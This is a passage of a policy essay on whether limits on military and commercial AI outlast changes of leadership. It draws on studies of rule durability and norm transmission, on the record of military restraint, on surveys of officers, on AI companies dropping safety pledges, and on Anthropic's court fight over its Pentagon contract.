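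Evidence on social responsibility is less convincing. Robert Davidson, Aiyesha Dey and Abbie Smith reported in *CEO Materialism and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019) that differences between individual chief executives explained 63 percent of the variation in companies' social responsibility scores. That figure may overstate executives' personal influence because boards choose executives who suit their plans, which is also the main weakness of Bertrand and Schoar's method. The scores also come from outside raters, so companies may earn them through publicity as well as conduct.

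### What carries over to AI limits

The studies of government suggest that AI rules are more likely to be repealed when opponents take power, that putting a rule in statute probably lowers this risk, and that most rules will survive any single turnover. The studies are much less informative about whether anyone still follows the surviving rules, because of how each study defines an ending or a change.

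| Study | What it counts | Would it detect a duty that people had stopped carrying out? |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | An agency ends, or changes its name, location and function | No |
| Lowande and Poznansky | A president revokes an order | No |
| Maltzman and Shipan | Congress amends a law | No |
| Berry, Burden and Howell | Congress ends, restructures or cuts a program | Partly, through its spending |
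| Freitas-Groff | A policy is no longer in place | No |
| Fee, Hadlock and Pierce | A company's investment or borrowing changes | Yes, but only for financial policy |
| Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw | A workplace's injury rate changes | Yes, if the neglect leads to injuries |

A rule may be much more likely to remain in force than to be followed. The earlier illustrative calculation assumed a 30 percent chance of repeal at each turnover. At the 11 percent average for executive orders, a rule would have a 63 percent chance (0.89⁴) of remaining in force after four presidential terms. If the same 20 percent risk of neglect applied in each term, the chance that the rule was both in force and still followed would be only 26 percent. The 63 percent figure is based on data from thousands of executive orders, but the 26 percent figure also depends on a guess about the rate of neglect, which nobody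 has measured in a comparable sample.

Using executive orders as a stand-in for defense directives adds uncertainty. Directives attract less public attention, which should help them last, but they rank below executive orders and their subject is changing quickly. An order on public land can stay relevant for decades, but a rule for testing one generation of AI may become obsolete while still in force, and none of these studies would count that as a failure.

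No large sample of AI rules exists, and most are too new for researchers to learn much from a survival study. They could start recording now, for each rule and each year, how many people work on it, how many reviews those people complete, how many waivers officials grant and whether anyone faces consequences for breaking it. Auditors have already gathered some of these figures for the Pentagon's test office and its civilian harm program. With the same records for a few dozen rules, researchers could estimate how often neglect follows a change of leader and how often it begins before one.

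## Experiments, field studies and surveys on whether culture outlasts leaders

A duty can also outlast the rule behind it if people have come to see it as part of the job. This is partly why Horowitz trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons.

Organizational culture here means what an organization's members do, and expect of one another, when nobody enforces a rule. Outsiders can observe it. For example, a program manager may delay a demonstration to finish a test that no superior will ask about, and colleagues may think less of a manager who skips it.

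Goodman and Dean (1982), in *Creating Long-Term Organizational Change*, suggest measuring how many people know how to do a behavior, do it, like doing it, agree with their colleagues that it is appropriate, and connect it with a wider value. They consider a behavior established only once people share norms or values that support it, because it then no longer depends on any one person. If a unit tests its drones only because one colonel insists, the practice may end when the colonel leaves.

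Counting how often people do something can be misleading. At one workplace that Goodman and Dean describe, every worker at first talked to a counterpart at the change of shift, but later each crew sent one representative. The crews talked less but still passed on what they needed to. Similarly, a fall in the number of weapons tests could mean either neglect or better-planned testing.

### Replacing people one at a time

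Psychologists can study how a culture survives turnover by replacing the members of a small group until nobody from the original group remains. They call each replacement a generation.

In 1961, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell used an optical illusion to test whether a group norm outlasts the people who introduced it. A still point of light in a dark room seems to move, and people who judge it alone typically report a movement of about four inches. Jacobs and Campbell filled groups mostly with confederates who reported 15 or 16 inches, and the real participants went along. The researchers then replaced the confederates one by one, and later the participants too. Baum, Richerson and colleagues recount in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving* that estimates gradually returned to normal over several generations. Jacobs and Campbell could still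 detect the effect of the exaggeration four or five generations after the last confederate left.

The norm faded because newcomers' own observations contradicted it. A safety norm could fade in the same way if its benefits are hard to see. For example, when a weapon nearly always works, new staff may conclude that testing it is a waste of time.

In 1977 Lynne Zucker repeated the experiment but varied how she described the task. Some participants simply worked with another person. Others were told that they belonged to an organization whose members would come and go, and in one version the senior member also held the office of light operator. The inflated estimates faded fastest when they came from just another person and barely faded when they came from an officeholder. Participants who had learned the estimates from an officeholder were also the hardest to talk out of them later. In a review,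 Zucker (1987) described institutional behavior as rule-like and embedded in formal structures that do not depend on particular people.

This is a reason to attach a safety duty to a permanent post instead of relying on one respected expert. But the office in Zucker's experiment preserved estimates that were wrong, so an office created to deploy weapons quickly could pass on its habits just as well.

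Following a real safety norm usually means giving something up. Baum and colleagues studied this in 2004 with groups of four students who chose between red and blue word puzzles. Solving a red puzzle paid each member 10 cents. A blue one paid 25 cents, but the group then had to wait one, two or three minutes before continuing. Since a puzzle took about a minute, red earned roughly 10 cents a minute, while blue earned 12.5, 8.3 or 6.3 cents, depending on the wait. A newcomer replaced one member every 12 minutes, for 10 to 15 generations.

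With the three-minute wait, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. With the two-minute wait, red paid only about 20 percent more than blue. Groups still favored red overall, but two of the six later shifted heavily toward blue. People can therefore learn to pass up a quick reward and teach newcomers to do the same, but the habit is less stable when its advantage is hard to notice.

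### Advice from one generation to the next

In these experiments, newcomers worked alongside experienced members. *Social Learning and Coordination Conventions in Inter-Generational Games* (Schotter and Sopher, 2000) studied a more abrupt turnover, in which both players left after a single round. Each player chose 1 or 2. If both chose 1, the first player earned 150 points and the second earned 50. If both chose 2, these payoffs were reversed. If they chose differently, neither earned anything. Each player then recommended a move to a successor and could write a note explaining it. Players received half of what their successors earned, so they had a reason to give good advice.

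In the main version, newcomers received advice and could see every earlier result. After 52 generations, the researchers started two more versions from that point. In one, players could see only the previous generation's result, and in the other they received no advice.

| What newcomers received | Generations | Share in which players coordinated | Chance that the next generation repeated a successful outcome |
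|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and the full history | 81 | 58% | About 48% |
| Advice and the last result only | 80 | 49% | 51% |
| The full history, without advice | 66 | 29% | 32% |

Players who had only the history did worse than the 37.5 percent they would have achieved by choosing at random with the probabilities that game theory recommends. A record of past decisions did not help players much unless someone also told them what to do with it. This suggests that a departing reviewer at a testing office should brief a successor in person as well as leave good files. But Schotter and Sopher ran only one chain of players in each version, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

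Even with advice, conventions did not last long. The most durable one in the main version carried over to the next generation 63 percent of the time, which implies about a 10 percent chance of lasting another five generations without a break (0.633⁵). It dominated the first 24 generations, nearly vanished for the next 42 and then returned.

Conventions were weakest among the players who gained least from them. After rounds that favored the first player, 14 of the 16 second players advised their successors to accept the same outcome, but nine of the 14 successors refused. Experienced staff may therefore sincerely defend a rule that disadvantages them and still fail to persuade their successors.

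Publicity can help a norm last. In the experiments in *Breeding Cooperation* (2019), advice from earlier generations had the strongest effect when everyone heard it and it generally recommended cooperation. But *The cultural transmission of cooperative norms* cites evidence that people adopt selfish norms more readily than cooperative ones. A new leader who publicly mocks a costly safety habit may therefore weaken it more easily than the previous leader built it.

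New norms can also form without anyone planning them. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* reports 2025 experiments in which chains of four people passed on short stories about imaginary creatures. New norms could emerge along the chain even when a story mentioned only, for example, that purple berries were poisonous to one group. Soldiers who warn each other that a drone misidentifies trucks in the rain might similarly end up with a shared rule against using it in bad weather.

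These experiments differed greatly from work in a defense department. Most lasted minutes or hours, and participants had no careers at stake and no superior who could dismiss them for following the old norm.

### Military culture in the Second World War

Before the Second World War, governments tried to restrain submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of poison gas. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro asked why only the restraint on gas largely held. He examined the armed services' prewar plans, doctrine and exercises to see how each expected to fight, then compared this with how it actually fought.

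| | Rules before the war | How the services preferred to fight | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Detailed rules that the main naval powers had accepted | Germany's submarine force prepared to attack trade; Britain's navy gave priority to its battle fleet | Germany abandoned its limits within months; Britain loosened its own more slowly |
| Bombing | Draft rules that never took effect | Britain's air force centered on bombing the enemy's homeland; Germany's gave more weight to supporting its army | Both sides were bombing cities by late 1940 |
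| Poison gas | A 1925 treaty against its use, which the US and Japan had not ratified | Most armies considered gas awkward and alien to their way of fighting | The main powers in Europe did not use it against each other in battle |

Legro argues that military services tended to escalate with weapons that suited their culture and to hold back with others. The strength of the law does not explain this pattern, since the rules on submarines were among the most precise and still collapsed.

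In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider using poison gas against Germany. They advised against it, and he complained that he could not overcome "the parsons and the warriors" at the same time. But their reasons were largely practical, including the danger of German retaliation and the problems gas would cause for the Allied armies in France. Japan used gas in China, which could not retaliate in kind, so fear of retaliation probably mattered as much as culture.

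Culture is also hard to separate from military need. Germany could not match Britain's surface fleet, which gave it a strong reason to rely on submarines whatever its officers believed. German aircraft had bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam before Britain began its campaign against German industry, which complicates Legro's contrast between the two air forces.

If he is right that military services show restraint mainly with weapons they dislike, their culture will restrain their use of autonomous weapons less as those weapons become central to how they fight.

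### Training and restraint in later wars

Later research has looked at whether training can create restraint. The International Committee of the Red Cross emphasized orders, discipline and sanctions in a 2004 study of how fighters behave. Its 2018 study, *The Roots of Restraint in War*, covered state armies and armed groups in several countries. It concluded that teaching the law works better when fighters also adopt the values behind it. They are then more likely to see restraint as part of who they are. It also found that informal pressure from comrades can strengthen or undermine what instructors teach.

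In *The Commander's Dilemma* (2018), Amelia Hoover Green explains that formal discipline is not enough because commanders need fighters to use violence when ordered and only then, but cannot watch all of them. She argues that continuing political education, which teaches fighters why they are fighting and why limits on violence serve that purpose, makes them easier to control. In El Salvador's civil war, the guerrillas invested heavily in this education. The United Nations commission that later collected reports of abuses attributed about 5 percent of them to the guerrillas and about 85 percent to the state's forces and their allies. But the guerrillas also depended on villagers for food and information, which gave them another reason for restraint.

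Andrew Bell reached a similar conclusion in a 2016 article on Uganda's civil wars. Yoweri Museveni's rebel army taught its recruits a code of conduct, punished offenders severely, and treated civilians much better than the government army did. After the rebels took power in 1986, their army grew quickly and absorbed former enemies, and its soldiers committed serious abuses in the north, even though Museveni was still in charge. A culture can weaken under the same leader if newcomers arrive faster than the organization can train them.

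Training does not always work, even in a professional army. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect, although most had received ethics training.

This research also concerns fighters who can hesitate before they shoot. With an autonomous weapon, restraint has to come from the people who design, test and launch it, many of whom will never see the result, so training for infantry soldiers may not carry over to a software team.

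### What officers think about autonomous weapons

Surveys suggest that many officers want to keep humans involved. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. Each officer rated their trust in nine imaginary AI systems that the Army used in a large war against an equally strong enemy. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of these systems to estimate how much each one affected trust. His scale runs from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), with 0.5 as neutral.

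| Feature of the system | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| The most civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −0.31 |
| The highest precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

On average, the officers trusted fully autonomous systems less than systems with shared control (0.59 versus 0.68), but their trust was still above neutral. The highest precision raised trust slightly more than full autonomy lowered it, so greater accuracy might make up for the trust lost by removing human control. Officers were warier of systems that were both fully autonomous and used for strikes, and some wrote that they would never trust AI with the final decision.

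Whether China or Russia also had the technology made no clear difference to the officers' trust in it. This is mildly encouraging, because leaders often cite foreign competition as a reason to loosen limits. But an officer could distrust a system and still want to deploy it for fear of falling behind.

The result on regulation weakens the case for relying on culture alone. Officers trusted AI more when outside rules governed it, and US and international regulation had nearly the same effect. If their trust depends partly on rules, they may not see professional judgment as a substitute for those rules. Lushenko suggests that approval by political authorities may also help shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong.

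Finnish officers gave similar answers. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys of students on the country's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. The students strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks if a human stayed "on the loop", meaning someone supervises the system and can intervene. This condition is weaker than requiring human approval of every attack, and many autonomous weapons could meet it.

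In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a 2009 battle in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy, so he authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He thinks AI might have flagged the contradictions in his information, but he opposes letting it make lethal decisions in close ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less confusing.

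His story could also support the opposite conclusion, since a human made the mistake despite having good information and years of doctrine to guide him. But he accepted responsibility at once, a professional habit that a weapon cannot have. If leaders remove the human decision, it becomes less clear who should accept responsibility.

None of these surveys followed the same officers through a change of leader. In 2019, Galliott and Wyatt surveyed Australian officer cadets on their willingness to deploy alongside autonomous weapons. Many of those cadets should now be junior officers, so a repeat survey could show whether their views have changed with experience, new commanders or better technology.

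### Would culture hold if the rules loosened?

Professional habits would probably slow the effects of a weaker rule, because experienced officers stay and teach newcomers after political appointees leave. Commanders also want weapons that work, and none of the 11 commanders Hegseth consulted chose to abolish the civilian harm program.

Leaders can also change an organization's habits by replacing its commanders, as the US Navy did in the Second World War. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan, abandoning rules that the United States had long defended. But peacetime exercises had taught submarine captains to be cautious, and many remained so after the order. By the historian Clay Blair's count, the navy replaced about 30 percent of its submarine captains in 1942 because they were unfit or had achieved too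 little. The habit of caution lasted until the navy found more aggressive captains, much longer than the legal restraint on sinking merchant ships.

Civilian leaders have similar powers today. The Senate must confirm generals and admirals, but the president can remove them from their posts without its consent. In February 2025 Trump and Hegseth removed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the head of the Navy and top military lawyers. Officers who remain may learn from this which opinions are risky to express, even if their private views stay the same.

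New units are another weak point. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command will have no habits of its own at first, although staff from the armed services will bring theirs. If its leaders choose staff mainly for speed, those staff will train the next group. Uganda's experience suggests that rapid growth would make careful habits harder to pass on.

Officers' stated views are also an uncertain guide to what they would do under orders. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, 26 of 40 volunteers obeyed instructions to keep giving what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level. Students he had asked to predict the result expected only about one person in 100 to go that far. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. He notes that officers may have no choice about adopting AI, though senior officers can influence how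 the military develops it and trains people to use it.

Culture is therefore likely to protect some limits better than others. Troops will quickly notice a drone that attacks their own side and warn others, but they may never learn that a targeting system misidentified a family far away, especially if the staff who investigate civilian harm have gone. Experience will reinforce habits that protect a weapon's users, but habits that protect strangers will need rules, investigators and training.

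Before the military relies on officers to check an AI system's recommendations, it could test whether they do. In an exercise, the system could recommend some targets that the organizers know to be wrong, and observers could record how often officers check and reject them. Repeating the exercise after a change of commander or a loosening of the rules would show whether officers still check when nobody requires it. The results would be more informative than another survey of whether officers value human judgment.

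## What AI companies did with their own commitments

Private companies make much of the AI whose recommendations officers have to check, and they have made safety commitments of their own. A handful of executives or directors can usually change these commitments. Since 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each dropped or failed to keep a prominent one. Each company had the same chief executive when it made the commitment as when the commitment ended.

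### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to that share, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. Executives also routinely rejected its requests for extra chips.

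Nobody had defined the pledge clearly enough to enforce it. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the total in the fourth year. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have given the team very little until mid-2026 without breaking the pledge.

The Superalignment team's position got worse after OpenAI's nonprofit board tried and failed to replace the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal power to dismiss him and did so on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and the team's co-leader, had voted to remove Altman. Sutskever lost his board seat and never went back to work at the company.

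Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with computing power worsened after this, and sources described Sutskever as the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. So turnover probably did weaken this commitment, through the loss of an internal sponsor rather than a change of chief executive.

Sutskever and his co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team of about 25 people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered that the company would put more emphasis on testing the models it was building than on theories about controlling future ones. That may be a good reason to change the research, but it doesn't explain why the team went ten months without the computing power OpenAI had promised. OpenAI did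 not respond to Kahn's questions. Fortune (2024) names eight more researchers who had left by that August, including the co-founder John Schulman.

Outsiders may have learned of the shortfall late because OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees at risk of losing shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. Altman said he had not known about this provision and that the company would fix it.

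OpenAI created a mission alignment team in September 2024. It disbanded the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other work, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. By early October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. Digital Market Reports wrote that month that he had called OpenAI's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when needed. In both cases, people who knew what earlier promises meant left the company or were moved to other work, though neither case proves that OpenAI broke a specific promise.

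On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. People who leave can speak more freely, but if many go at once, few will remain to teach newcomers why a safeguard exists.

### What two states required of OpenAI

Altman's dismissal and return also led OpenAI to try to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission.

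The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set overlapping conditions for OpenAI. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety questions, those directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety and security committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk limits would allow it.

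Unlike the computing pledge, these undertakings give an outside party a veto. The California memorandum ends only if OpenAI and the attorney general both agree in writing, and it would still bind the company under a new chief executive. A San Francisco court settles disputes over it.

There are still several ways around it. Many of the nonprofit's powers last only while it holds a special class of shares, and the memorandum lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give them up. The board must tell California 21 days before it consents to a change of control or mission. That gives the attorney general time to act but no automatic veto, although Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* notes that both states reserved the right to go to court. Most of the nonprofit's directors can also sit on the company's board, since the conditions require only two who do not. Both states elect their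 attorneys general, so enforcement could weaken after an election.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 board arguably tried to, and its defeat supports his doubts. The safety committee could face the same resistance from staff and investors if it stopped a lucrative release, though it could now cite written commitments to two states.

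### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's pledge lasted longer. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI. That June Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles listing four kinds of AI the company would not pursue, including weapons, other technology mainly meant to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. Pichai added that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as training and cybersecurity.

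Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, with Pichai still in charge. In a blog post that day, James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer rules out weapons.

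Hassabis once wanted a stricter limit. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he and his co-founders reportedly obtained a promise that the military would not use their technology. A commitment can therefore end because its original supporters come to see the situation differently.

The pledge had also lost some of its defenders. Employees had won it by protesting, but in April 2024 Google fired dozens of workers after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business during the Maven dispute, had left in 2019. These departures may have made the pledge easier to drop, but Pichai could have kept it.

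### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built more protection into its structure. It is a public benefit corporation, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose some of its directors. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would eventually select a majority of the board. It also wrote that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

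The trust had no veto over Anthropic's best-known commitment, which was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in September 2023, set out stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. PC Gamer quotes the original statement that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause, even though Dario Amodei had been chief executive throughout.

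Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- If one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.
- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous. Claude passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove it could help someone make a weapon, and by the time longer laboratory studies ended, stronger models were available.
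- Governments had done little to regulate AI safety.
- No single company could achieve some of the safeguards that later models would need, such as protection against the most capable state hackers.

Anthropic also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition", according to Firstpost. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that, without regulation, no company could slow down alone.

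The commitment had been weakening for some time: as with the Pentagon's autonomy directive, the best-known promise stayed in place while the exceptions grew. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, write that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic extended this exception to cases where a rival was about to reach one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats that the new security standard had to stop, according to its published version history (Anthropic 2026).

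The new policy keeps the ASL-3 protections whatever competitors do. It also commits Anthropic to delay development if it has a clear lead or if all its serious competitors have strong safety measures. These conditions are consistent with Anthropic's argument about competition, because it promises to wait mainly when waiting would not help a careless rival overtake it. But Anthropic decides whether it has a clear lead, and it has a strong incentive to conclude that a rival is close behind.

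In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders consider the change a broken commitment, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Williams and Freund ultimately viewed the change more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also welcome its new duty to publish regular reports on the overall risk of its models. But they concede that a report admitting unacceptable risk would not cause the same alarm as a company breaking a promise to stop. If Anthropic had broken the old commitment, journalists and employees would have had a clear violation to point to.

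In April 2026 Anthropic strengthened the trust by giving it the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve or reject the reviewers. However, this power comes from the same policy that the board can amend after only consulting the trust. By May 2026 Anthropic had issued eight versions of that policy in 32 months, compared with three versions of the Pentagon's directive in 14 years.

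### Does competition end more commitments than turnover?

| Commitment | How long it lasted | Change of chief executive | Reason the company gave | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a fifth of its computing power for alignment | 10 months, and never met | None, apart from five days in November 2023 | None for the shortfall | The team's main sponsor lost his influence |
| Google: no AI for weapons | 6 years and 8 months | None | Global competition and national security | Employees had less power to object |
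| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | 2 years and 5 months | None | Competition, little regulation and unclear tests | The next safeguards looked much more costly |

By this count, competition contributed to the end of two commitments, and turnover below the chief executive contributed to the end of one. But none of the three companies had a lasting change of chief executive while its commitment was in force, so no new leader had the chance to drop one, as new defense secretaries did. A fair test would compare companies that faced the same rivals, some with new leaders and some without. Studies of other industries suggest that policies change when a board replaces a chief executive because of poor results.

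The companies' explanations also need some caution, because blaming competition sounds better than admitting that a promise has become bad for business, though both can be true. Anthropic kept the safeguards it said it could maintain on its own and gave up the promise that might have stopped its business. OpenAI allowed for a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

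For now, competition is probably a greater danger to company commitments than a change of leader. A new leader arrives only occasionally and may like the policy they inherit, but rivals put pressure on a company all the time. They can also make a commitment harder to keep even if its text and its defenders' views stay the same. But competition did not decide every case. Two days after its new policy took effect, Anthropic refused to give up another commitment, even though refusing put its military business at risk.

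### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

The US military began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms ruled out two military uses, which the appeals court later quoted as "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

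In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic's new safety policy took effect, and gave him three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. This timeline comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the later appeals opinion. Hegseth was already secretary when the Pentagon signed the 2025 contract, so turnover does not explain the change in its position.

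Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these actions, taken on 27 February and 3 March. On 6 March the Defense Department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The military had reportedly used Claude in the opening attacks on Iran on 28 February, a day after the government's first actions against the company.

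The department's case rested largely on a memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He cited Anthropic's refusal of the new terms, its ability to alter Claude's safeguards, and an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. News reports in the court record linked the episode to the January 2026 raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela.

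The military's worry about uncertainty had some basis, because the limits were imprecise. Just Security notes that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, and describes a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that someone spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks scatter before the drones arrive and each drone searches for a tank on its own, it is unclear whether a human still chose the targets. A supplier and a commander could easily disagree about whether a contract allows this. The department and its supplier could have negotiated a better definition, but the department instead demanded that the limits be removed.

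### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March, but on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026)). MeriTalk reported that for now Anthropic could work with other agencies but not with the Pentagon, and that defense contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

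Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. She wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she saw no genuine fear of sabotage at the Pentagon, since it had continued to seek work with Anthropic after designating it.

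The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas upheld the designation under a broader 2018 procurement law. The majority held that even a well-intentioned supplier can be a risk under this law. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. They also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

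Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deliberate subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law in her case, so both rulings can stand. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit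 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The designation remains in force in the meantime.

### What a contract can protect

Anthropic's commitment survived, but it no longer restrains the military, which can avoid the contract's limits by buying from another company. The Pentagon could not change the terms without Anthropic's agreement, so in that sense Anthropic held a veto, but only over the use of Claude.

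The "any lawful use" term would have removed even that. A supplier that agrees to every lawful use sets no limits beyond the law, and no US law bans autonomous weapons. The remaining limits would be those in the Pentagon's own directive, which the secretary can change.

The other side has a serious democratic argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a different executive might impose limits that most Americans would reject. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but it does not explain why Hegseth also tried to stop defense contractors from using Claude in their civilian work.

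The punishment may matter more than the lost contract, because other companies can see it. The technology industry association CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. A chief executive who wants to restrict military use now has to consider that the company could lose other customers as well as the Pentagon.

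NSPM-11, the president's June 2026 memorandum, turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. It told agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade AI that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually do all of these things. Soldiers have an obvious interest in software that nobody can switch off during a battle, but a supplier without any technical control may be unable to enforce a limit on use, or even to notice a violation. The military could then ignore a limit that was still in the contract.

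The memorandum's order to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies also covers subcontractors. Agencies can end a contract "for default", which treats the supplier as having broken the contract, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. An agency that needs the company can grant an exception of up to one year, but the agency's head must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

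The memorandum does not expressly ban contractual limits on use, but the law firm Crowell & Moring reads it as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want such limits. FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* links the termination clause to the dispute with Anthropic. The memorandum forbids surveillance only when it is "unauthorized or unlawful", so officials decide what to authorize within the law.

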